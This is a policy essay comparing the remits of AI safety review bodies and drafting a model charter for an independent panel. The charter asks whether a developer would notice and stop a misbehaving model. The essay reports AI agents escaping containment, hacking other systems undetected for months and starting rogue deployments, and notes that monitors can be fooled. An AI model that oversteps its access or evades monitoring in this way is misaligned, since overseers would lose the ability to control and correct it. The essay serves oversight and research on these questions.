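The remits of the bodies that review AI safety are harder to read and compare than the vaccine committee's old and new charters, because they come from several kinds of document. A law defines the remit of the EU's scientific panel. The American testing centre works from a statement by a cabinet secretary, and no replacement was published when the centre's work changed a great deal in 2026. Other reviewers work inside AI companies or by agreement with them.

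### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules, and Article 68 provides for a scientific panel to advise it. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

Most of the panel's tasks support someone else's work. It helps develop methods for testing models, advises on which models need stricter rules, and assists national regulators who ask for help. It can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The EU AI Act's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) allows this when the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules. Suspicion is a low threshold, so the panel can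 raise an alert even about a model that nobody has tested properly.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for using this power. Members may decide "at any time" to prepare an alert or take up another of the panel's tasks on their own initiative, which is a much clearer power of self-referral than the UN panel has. Sending the alert requires a majority of all members, or 31 of the 60, so if only 40 vote, 78% of them must be in favour.

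The access clause limits the usefulness of self-referral. If the panel wants documents from a company, a rapporteur (the member leading a task) must ask the AI Office, with the backing of at least a third of the members. The Commission appoints rapporteurs but does not have to appoint one for an inquiry that members start themselves, so such an inquiry might have nobody entitled to ask for documents. Members would also be unpaid for it, because the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requested. They could still work from public material, and the EU AI Act lets an alert include information they gathered themselves.

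When a rapporteur submits a complete request for a company's documents, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether they are necessary and whether asking for them is proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can request them from the company. Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may see the documents. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would then come from members who had not seen them. The rapporteur could presumably describe the documents in general terms, but a cautious member might reasonably hesitate to vote for an accusation on that basis.

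The AI Office then has another two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert. The regulation requires it to give reasons for refusing a request for documents, but not for closing an alert. The panel's opinions and recommendations are public unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The list of things to publish does not mention alerts, so the public might never learn that the panel sent one.

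If the AI Office acts, it can demand information, evaluate the model or require the company to restrict or withdraw it. Three panel members must then advise the Commission on the measures. The panel can therefore advise on whether a model should stay on the market only after the AI Office has decided to act.

### The British and American institutes

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to keep the country from being surprised by rapid advances in AI. The institute's founding paper listed loss of control among the subjects for testing, along with misuse, effects on society and the security of AI systems. Under the paper, the institute is not a regulator, and its tests do not certify any system as safe.

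In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasised weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its research on loss of control over AI largely continued, although many people took the new name as a retreat from safety in the wider sense. In July 2025 it launched a fund for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The institute tests unreleased models by agreement with developers, who can refuse.

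The American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In his statement on the 2025 change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

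The word "demonstrable" works as an evidence rule that favours harms someone can show in a test today over harms that more capable models might cause later. Loss of control has usually been one of the later harms, but the words "such as" leave the list open. In 2026 companies and journalists reported AI agents breaking into systems they were not supposed to access, so the centre could now argue that part of the loss-of-control risk has become demonstrable.

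The centre has had good access to models. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. But the access agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

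In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order. White House officials also had it take down the May announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models for the government, so it was still answering roughly the same question, but no longer for the public. Officials have some reason for secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model attacks computer networks could help an attacker choose which model to use. They have less reason to withhold a summary of which risks the centre tested and which it did not.

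Control of the centre has also moved towards the White House. Lutnick had invited two White House officials months earlier to manage it jointly with him, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's.

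The June order, Executive Order 14409, created a separate review. National security agencies measure the cyber capabilities of AI models against a classified threshold, and participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access to models that cross it. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves nobody outside to catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. Her proposal would make the assessments more reliable, but they would still cover only cyber capabilities. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

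### Reviewers chosen by the companies

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee made up of board members. When the board created it in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman left the committee that September, when it became an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. OpenAI announced then that managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

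When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that its Safety and Security Committee would stay under the nonprofit parent and could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Few outside panels have that power. But the announcement did not require the committee to publish its decisions, so outsiders may not know how closely it examined a release before approving it.

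Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let outsiders publish their view of its reasoning. In 2025 it wrote a report on the risk that one of its models would sabotage the work of people relying on it, for example by quietly corrupting safety research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report that October. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but disagreed with parts of the argument. In February 2026, Anthropic added outside review of some risk reports to its safety policy and promised reviewers versions with few or no redactions.

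METR had to judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, which is more demanding than checking whether Anthropic had followed its own rules. The Oxburgh panel was never asked to make that kind of judgment about the temperature record. Still, Anthropic had chosen both the reviewer and the risk to be reviewed, and reviewers learn less if they can only read about an experiment and not repeat it.

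### The remits compared

The table sets out these remits with those of the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*.

| Body | Question put | Exclusions | Access | Self-referral | Output | Who can change the remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Which general-purpose models pose serious risks, and how should regulators test them? | Purely military systems; most purely internal uses | Company documents, through the AI Office | Yes | Alerts, opinions and recommendations | EU legislators; the Commission for procedures |
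| UK AI Security Institute | What can advanced models do, and how well do safeguards work? | Bias and free speech are not a focus | Models, if developers agree | Yes, within its mission | Research and some test results | Ministers |
| CAISSI (US) | Which capabilities threaten national security? | None stated | Models, if developers agree | Not specified | Internal assessments | The commerce secretary; in practice also the White House |
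| OpenAI's committee | Are safety measures good enough for a release? | None stated | Company briefings and reports | Yes, within the company | Internal decisions | OpenAI's board, within its commitments to two states |
| METR's 2025 review | Does Anthropic's report support its conclusion about sabotage? | Other risks | What Anthropic shares | None | Public review | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
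| UN panel | What does existing research show about opportunities, risks and impacts? | Military domain | None guaranteed | Thematic briefs | Annual report and briefs | General Assembly |
| *International AI Safety Report* | What is known about emerging risks? | Bias, privacy, environment and copyright, since 2026 | None guaranteed | Writers choose topics within the scope | Public report | Its chair and writers, with government advisers |

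An official deciding what to do about a powerful new model might want answers to five questions. In the next table, a question is "required" if the body must answer it under its founding text or agreed task, "permitted" if the wording covers it without requiring an answer, "excluded" if a clause or working rule keeps it out, and "unaddressed" if the text neither covers nor excludes it.

| Body | Could the developer lose control of this model? | Is its safety evidence sufficient? | What follows if AI automates AI research? | What are the military risks? | Should training or release wait? |
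|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Permitted: Article 90(1) | Permitted: Article 68(3), on testing methods | Permitted, with a gap for internal use: recitals 97 and 110 | Excluded for purely military systems: Article 2(3) | Release: permitted once the AI Office acts, Article 19(4) of the regulation. Training: unaddressed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Permitted: 2023 paper, list of test subjects | Excluded as a verdict: 2023 paper, no certifying as safe | Permitted: 2023 paper, mission to avoid surprise | Unaddressed | Excluded as a decision: 2023 paper, not a regulator |
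| CAISSI (US) | Unaddressed: 2025 statement, "demonstrable risks" | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Permitted in part: 2025 statement, foreign systems and weapons | Unaddressed |
| OpenAI's committee | Permitted: 2024 announcement, oversight of launches | Required: same clause | Permitted: OpenAI's 2025 risk framework, self-improvement | Unaddressed | Release: permitted, 2024 power to delay. Training: unaddressed |
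| METR's 2025 review | Required in part: the task covered sabotage by the model | Required: same task | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| UN panel | Permitted in general: mandate on "risks" | Unaddressed | Permitted: mandate on "impacts" | Excluded: recital on the non-military domain | Excluded: "non-prescriptive" |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Permitted in general: scope, "emerging risks" | Unaddressed for single models | Permitted: same scope | Unaddressed | Excluded: no policy recommendations |

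Some of these entries are judgement calls that another reader might classify differently. But "required" appears only in the rows for OpenAI's committee and METR's review, both set up by developers. Governments have mostly permitted their own bodies to examine the hard questions and left the experts to decide whether to do so. That can work while the experts are willing and well funded, but a body can drop a permitted question without breaking any rule or telling anyone.

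No review body has to say whether training should wait. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but by then the model exists and the company's own staff may have used it for months. This matters most for automated AI research, because before selling its best model, a developer would probably use it to build the next one. One recital to the EU's AI Act lists models that train other models among possible systemic risks. Under another, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that automated research is essential to the next product, but the panel would have to win that argument before it could examine the risk.

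Military risk gets the least coverage. Only the American centre is clearly allowed to examine it, and only in part. There are respectable reasons for leaving it out (the EU, for instance, has limited power over its members' defence), but together these choices mean that no public body has a clear duty to assess how armed forces use AI.

### The reviewers proposed in late 2026

On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the external auditor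 is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended.

An auditor can answer that question with a clear yes even if the controls are too weak. Suppose a company intends its monitoring to catch 90% of a model's attempts to break into other systems, and the auditor confirms that it does. If the model makes 1,000 attempts a year, 100 go undetected. The auditor is not asked whether 100 is tolerable. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

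Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader task that month in an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would verify that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Assessing the training process would bring reviewers in before a model is finished, which none of the founding texts in the table guarantees.

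In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitment, which OpenAI had also made, but thought the companies were not giving the full access they had promised. He attributed this partly to intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company wants to protect. A charter could address this by listing what evaluators may not see and requiring them to report when these restrictions affect a conclusion.

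The November essay also outlined a law with five elements, and each would put a different question to reviewers or officials.

- Risk assessment requirements would have an auditor ask whether a company has described its risks honestly and completely.
- Testing and auditing would ask what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold.
- Embedded evaluators would ask whether the company does what it says.
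- Speed limits on self-improvement would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger".
- Pacing the frontier would let the government block training that it judges too risky.

Amodei thinks a general pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but the outline still goes further than any remit in the table because it would require somebody to decide whether a particular training run should wait. Somebody also needs to report by day 60 of the waiting period on whether the stronger model is safe to use for research. Otherwise, the developer can simply wait and then carry on.

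Mowshowitz asked who would audit the risk reports and who would decide what they must contain. He doubted that a law could define the reports well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. He pointed out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy of its own. A company with two documents may show reviewers the less revealing one, so the charter should specify which one they assess.

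Anthropic had circulated a more cautious bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei wrote in the November essay that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

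The court test in the leaked bill sets a very high threshold because it requires the government to show that the danger is imminent. If evaluators reported only that they could not rule out a catastrophe, the government would lose. One argument for a high threshold is that a government able to block models on suspicion might use that power against companies it dislikes. But the test could require strong evidence without requiring imminent danger, and once loss of control is imminent, a warning may come too late to help.

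The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, promises outside testing "where appropriate". A company that considers testing inappropriate for a model can therefore skip it and still say it has kept the promise. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It also does not give outside testers a question to answer.

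The White House has not released the charter of the US administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The fullest account is N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on a copy that Politico obtained. The force is to identify measures that would help government and companies respond to threats to the country. It must also report on AI risks, emphasizing civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The charter singles out biosecurity and the water supply. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it also proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

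None of the reported questions is about loss of control or whether a company's safety evidence is good enough, although "standards for advanced models" could cover both. The charter includes a question about the possible effects of too much regulation, but none about too little. In MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew whether the force's leader, intelligence director Jay Clayton, would review the most advanced models as part of his new role.

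Scott Kupor, one of the force's vice chairs, has interpreted its task more broadly. In an interview reported by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the force was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself. He suggested that outside auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance. He also argued against slowing development, so the force seems unlikely to recommend a reviewer who could tell a company to wait. Its members are mostly government officials. They have 120 days to report, which gives a deadline of 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement on 4 October, unless the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, extends the work.

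## Drafting a charter that keeps difficult questions in scope

The six AI companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the companies have so little time to draft the auditors' terms, a company may well ask its auditor to do very little.

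The model charter below is for a more independent reviewer. A government commissions twelve outside experts to review the safety evidence of one company that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The company signs the charter too, either by choice or because a law or government contract requires it. The panel reports every six months and must answer four questions:

- Is the evidence enough to conclude that the developer would notice, and could stop, a model acting against its instructions?
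- How much could the model help someone cause mass casualties, with its safeguards on and with them removed?
- How much is AI speeding up the developer's own research, and are its safety tests keeping pace?
- Do the answers also hold for models that the developer uses internally and has not released?

In the table, a precedent is a similar rule that an existing panel, law or official code uses. A proposal has no close precedent.

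| Clause | Weak wording | Stronger wording | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named questions | The panel will advise on AI safety. | Every report shall answer each question in the annex. An answer may be short, but the panel may not leave it out. | Precedent: National Academies reviewers check reports against the whole statement of task |
| Forms of answer | The panel will give its best assessment. | Each answer shall be a finding with a level of confidence, a range of expert judgement with reasons, or "cannot be answered" with the reason and the evidence needed. | Proposal, though the IPCC and SAGO have written answers like these |
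| Exclusions | The panel's activities are limited to the non-military domain. | The panel shall not assess how armed forces use the model, because [reason]. It shall read this exclusion narrowly, and [named body] has agreed in writing to take the subject. | Part precedent: the UK code wants overlapping remits clarified in writing |
| Self-referral | The panel may suggest topics. | Any three members may add a question. Each member may support one such request a year. | Part precedent: the EU panel can start its own work, but needs a majority to send an alert |
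| Access | The panel may request relevant information. | The developer shall give the panel the access its own risk assessors have, with the exceptions in the annex. The panel shall publish every refusal, the reason given and the answers it affects. | Part precedent: evaluators embedded at Anthropic; the duty to publish refusals is a proposal |
| Types of advice | The panel's advice shall be non-prescriptive. | The panel shall present findings, options and recommendations separately. Each recommendation shall state the goal it assumes. | Part precedent: the UK code separates types of option |
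| Dissent | The panel shall work by consensus. | Each answer shall record how many members support it. Any member may add a dissent of up to 500 words. | Precedent for dissent; the count is a proposal |
| Amendment | The government may amend these terms at any time. | The government shall publish any change, with reasons, 60 days before it takes effect. No change shall apply to a report already under way. | Part precedent: US agencies must publish changes |
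| Expiry | The government may stand the panel down. | The panel ends after two years unless renewed, but not before it publishes the report in progress. Each answer shall name a date or event after which it lapses. | Part precedent: the two-year limit in US law |
| Response | The government will take the advice into account. | Within 30 days, the government shall publish a reply to each answer, including how it will obtain any missing evidence. | Part precedent: the UK code wants reasons for rejecting advice; the deadline is a proposal |

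### Questions the panel has to answer

Listing specific questions in the charter guards against omissions such as copyright, which two international reports on AI largely left out. The main drawback is the time each question takes. Twelve members who each give ten days to a report have 120 days in total. If they keep 40 for drafting and for questions they add themselves, the remaining 80 allow 20 days for each of four named questions, hardly more than the 15 that the Oxburgh panel spent at the university on its single task. Four questions is about the limit for a panel without paid staff. A government that wants a fifth should pay for more help or remove one of the others.

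Under the UK Government's code, the chair must make sure that the volume of work does not compromise the rigour of discussion. A chair can cite that duty as a reason for keeping an answer to two sentences when nothing has changed since the last report.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar overload at the international AI summits, where the third host had added subjects such as the future of work. It proposes a core track for governing the most advanced AI and a second track for wider subjects. A panel can copy this by reserving days for its named questions and keeping added questions out of those days.

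The clause on forms of answer guards against false precision, such as the "extremely unlikely" rating from the WHO's joint study in Wuhan. Some questions about AI may have no reliable numerical answer for years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the methods engineers use for nuclear reactors suit frontier models poorly, because these models have general-purpose capabilities and work in open-ended environments. Testing has a related limit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to ensure that results show much beyond the settings of the test.

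"Cannot be answered" is easy to abuse. A divided panel could write it four times to avoid an argument, so the clause also requires the panel to name the evidence it would need. Readers can then check whether the panel ever asked for that evidence. Developers could also abuse the phrase by withholding records to prevent a possible bad finding. The annex should therefore state in advance that the government will treat an unanswered question as giving no assurance. *Lessons learnt from other scientific panels on, or related to, human health*, by Edwards and Goh, compares six panels to advise the designers of a new one on drug-resistant infections. It likewise warns against mistaking an absence of evidence for an absence of effect.

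The exclusions clause guards against a limit being extended to other subjects, as the UN panel's military limit was extended to part of biology. But someone has to find another body willing to take the excluded subject, and for military AI there may not be one. In that case, the charter should state that no public body assesses the subject. Few ministers would want to sign that statement, so some might look harder for a body to do the work.

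Some duplication of the work of company auditors and government institutes is useful, though critics may object to it. If two reviewers each miss a serious flaw 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. The benefit is smaller in practice, because reviewers who read the same company documents will make some of the same mistakes. Edwards and Goh found that the experience of two older panels, on food security and natural resources, pointed to a greater risk from too little contact with other organizations than from duplication.

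### Questions the panel adds

No drafter can foresee every question, so the panel needs some power to take up questions without being asked. Most of the panels that Edwards and Goh studied received their tasks from above, and the one on food security had its report topics fixed about five years ahead. Edwards and Goh suggested that the new panel on drug-resistant infections combine requested reports with work it starts itself.

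The threshold matters a great deal. Suppose each of the twelve members independently has a 30% chance of considering a question worth asking. The chance that a majority of at least seven will support it is about 4%, while the chance that at least three will is about 75%. Real experts influence each other, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how easily a majority rule can block an unusual question, which the clause is meant to prevent.

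The drawback is that three members with a political aim could add a question designed to embarrass the developer or the government. The charter limits the damage by letting each member support only one request a year, so the panel can't add more than four questions in that time. The whole panel also writes the answer, so the three members don't control its conclusions.

### Access, refusals and dangerous details

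The access clause is meant to prevent another inquiry with as little access as the joint study in Wuhan had. Its exact wording determines how much a developer's lawyers can dispute. The EU's AI Act mentions access through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, a draft EU rule specifies that these means include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure the model runs on and every level of access that the company's employees have. The institute expects the clearer text to reduce the risk of long legal battles.

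One developer already grants similar access by agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public.

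Other reviewers have worked under weaker terms. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked another company. It then let three outside researchers investigate only one week of the two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers know this only because the review opens with a statement of its scope and access.

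The charter should require the panel to publish refusals, not just allow it to. In early 2026 METR assessed the AI agents that four large developers used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any of the companies could have left silently partway through. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected which redactions it challenged. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. A reviewer who can choose whether to publish a refusal must weigh candour against future access. If the charter requires publication, the reviewer does not have to make that choice, and the company has less reason to resent the reviewer.

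Some details should stay secret, because a full account of how to evade a developer's monitoring could help attackers or a misbehaving model. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, accepts redactions that protect security, public safety, privacy, customers' information and intellectual property. The redaction process must have a time limit, so that a company can't delay a report indefinitely. The UK Government's code allows committees to put sensitive information in an undisclosed annex. The panel could publish its answer and put the details in such an annex for cleared officials.

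Even a justified redaction can leave readers unable to judge an argument. In November METR reported on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It noted that some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk were missing from the public version, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. The charter should require the panel to disclose any redaction that affects an answer. If the panel and the developer disagree about one, a security-cleared judge should decide. (The judge is a proposal.)

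Reviewers who hold secrets also become targets for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it increased its security spending. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, 2026), a British defence think tank, has proposed matching each type of access to its security risks and controls. Google, which has an interest in how much access reviewers get, supported this work. The safest arrangement for the most sensitive material is to let panel members read it on the developer's premises and take nothing away, though this slows their work.

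### Findings, advice and disagreement

The clause on types of advice guards against recommendations presented as findings, such as the UN panel's "promising option". Under the UK Government's code, committees that offer several options should explain whether the options differ because of alternative interpretations of the evidence, uncertainty in the evidence, or social, ethical or economic considerations.

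For this panel, the three types of advice might look like this:

- Finding: the developer monitors 90% of its AI agents' activity.
- Options: it could extend monitoring to the other 10%, or stop using agents there.
- Recommendation: it should stop using agents there until monitoring is in place, if the goal is to notice nearly every serious attempt to break the rules.

If the charter requires the panel to state its findings separately from its recommendations, someone who thinks a recommendation is too expensive can still accept the finding. This separation is also the best available answer to the worry that recommendations politicise a panel, because a nervous government can remove the power to recommend and keep the duty to publish findings. However, the requirement makes reports longer, and a journalist can still put the recommendation in the headline and omit the goal it serves.

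The dissent clause guards against bargaining over wording, which may have produced the joint study's rating of the laboratory theory. It also saves time. Edwards and Goh report that the food security panel drew criticism for its slow, consensus-based process. Morse and colleagues suggested that the UN panel's annual report include every credible position. That would show readers where uncertainty lies, but someone would have to decide which positions are credible. A right to dissent avoids that decision. Under the UK code, minority positions should also go on the record, but members should then support the committee's position, which dissenters on this panel would not have to do.

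The main drawback of a dissent clause is that opponents of a report will quote the dissent. Recording how many members supported it helps, because a journalist who quotes one dissenter can also see that eleven members disagreed. The clause does nothing if the government appoints twelve people who think alike. Edwards and Goh describe a radiation safety commission with well-documented procedures. Its critics still accuse it of leaving out evidence, and they have a competing panel to turn to.

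### Amending, ending and answering

A charter's strongest clauses are of little use if the commissioning body can quietly delete them. The amendment clause guards against unannounced changes like those made to the American testing centre's work in 2026. The 60-day delay would be harmful in an emergency, so it should apply only to changes that remove or narrow part of the charter. The government could then add a question the same day.

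The expiry clause guards against outdated reassurance, such as ministers' use of the Southwood report for years after 1989. Answers about AI go out of date much faster. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed models as they had stood on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) said that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. A sensible rule is that an answer lapses after six months or when the developer starts using a much stronger model, whichever comes first. This rule will leave some periods with no valid answer.

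Limiting the panel itself to two years makes it easier for a government to agree to the charter, but it may leave nobody to press for action after the panel ends. Edwards and Goh saw this danger in the short-lived panel that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, the most independent of the six panels they studied.

The duty to respond guards against neglect of a panel's caveats, such as Southwood's warning about what would follow if his group was wrong. Under the UK Government's principles, ministers who reject advice should explain why, and should normally meet the chair first. Responding takes officials' time and may produce bland replies, but replying to each answer separately at least makes it obvious which one the government has avoided.

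A government or developer may refuse to sign such a charter. Prospective members have the most leverage before they accept, because the commissioning body wants to be able to name them as members. Terms can improve during negotiation. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and days later Anthropic announced terms that gave it no veto over METR's findings. The open letter on minimum conditions had appeared a month earlier, but nobody has shown that it caused the change. If the commissioning body still refuses, the prospective members can publish the draft with the rejected clauses marked, then decide whether the remaining job is worth taking.

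A charter cannot stop a determined government from abolishing a panel, but it can make abolition slower and more visible. The government can pay the full two years' budget in advance to an outside trustee. This would also ease money problems, which are common. Edwards and Goh found that all the panels more than five years old had acknowledged financial difficulties. The panel can also deposit its requests, refusals and draft answers with a national academy, which would publish everything except security-sensitive material if the panel ended early. Both arrangements are proposals. Members could continue their work privately, as David Nutt did, but they would lose their access to the developer.

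### One question from start to finish

The first named question is whether the evidence is enough to conclude that the developer would notice a model acting against its instructions and could stop it. Because the evidence must be "enough to conclude" this, the answer is no when there is no evidence either way.

Before the review starts, the government publishes definitions in the annex. "Acting against instructions" means a serious act, such as disabling monitoring or breaking into another system. In at least 95% of serious attempts, the developer must notice within a day and stop the model within another day. These choices are the charter's risk assessment policy.

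The panel then treats noticing and stopping as separate questions, because good evidence on one may reveal little about the other. For example, METR's assessment of the four developers covered "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

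That is fairly good evidence that those developers could have stopped a large rogue deployment at the time. It is much weaker evidence that they would have noticed a small one, because an active investigation begins only after someone suspects a problem. METR also found that real monitoring systems had caught many harmful acts but varied in quality and could be fooled. According to The Indian Express, agents in the episode OpenAI disclosed in July hacked through several systems for two months before anyone realised what they were doing. A panel that gave a single answer covering both noticing and stopping could easily have missed this weakness.

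The panel next asks the developer for a map of which agents it monitors, the results of tests in which staff secretly plant misbehaviour, records of real alerts and what staff did about them, and the results of shutdown drills. Members may need AI to read so many records, but they should check a sample by hand. METR's chief scientist said the AI METR used to analyse the OpenAI episode was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

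Suppose the developer hands over everything and the results look excellent. Staff planted 59 serious attempts, and the monitors caught every one within a day. That is just enough to rule out a detection rate below 95% (0.95^59 = 0.048). But the monitors cover only 90% of the agents' activity. If attempts are equally likely in the other 10%, and nobody would notice them there, the overall rate could be as low as

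0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

or about 86%. The developer also ran ten shutdown drills, and all of them worked. Ten successes can rule out only a success rate below about 74%. The chance of both noticing and stopping an attempt could therefore be as low as

0.855 × 0.74 = 0.63

or 63%. The developer passed every test, and the evidence still falls far short of the threshold. To reach 95% overall, it would need to monitor all its agents and pass about 119 tests of each kind without a failure. The panel can put that in its report, and the developer then knows what to do.

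Even those results would depend on whether the planted attempts resemble what a model would do. In early 2026, agents were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering, so a human tester may have been harder to catch than a model. That could change as models improve, which is another reason the answer should expire.

If the evidence is thinner, the panel gives a range of expert judgement. Its answer on noticing might read:

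> **Range of expert judgement.** The developer planted 12 attempts and caught all of them, which rules out only detection rates below about 78%. Eight members think the developer would probably notice a serious attempt within a day. Four doubt this because nobody planted an attempt among the agents that maintain the monitoring software. All twelve members agree that the evidence does not meet the 95% threshold. A larger test that includes those agents would probably settle most of the disagreement.

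If the developer refuses access to records the panel needs, the answer might read:

> We cannot answer this question because the developer refused access. On 2 March we asked for January's monitoring alerts and the records of how staff responded. The developer refused on 9 March, citing customers' privacy, and later declined our offer to read the records with customers' names removed. We therefore do not know whether staff act on alerts, or whether the developer would notice a serious attempt. Reading one month of records on the developer's premises would probably be enough to answer the question.

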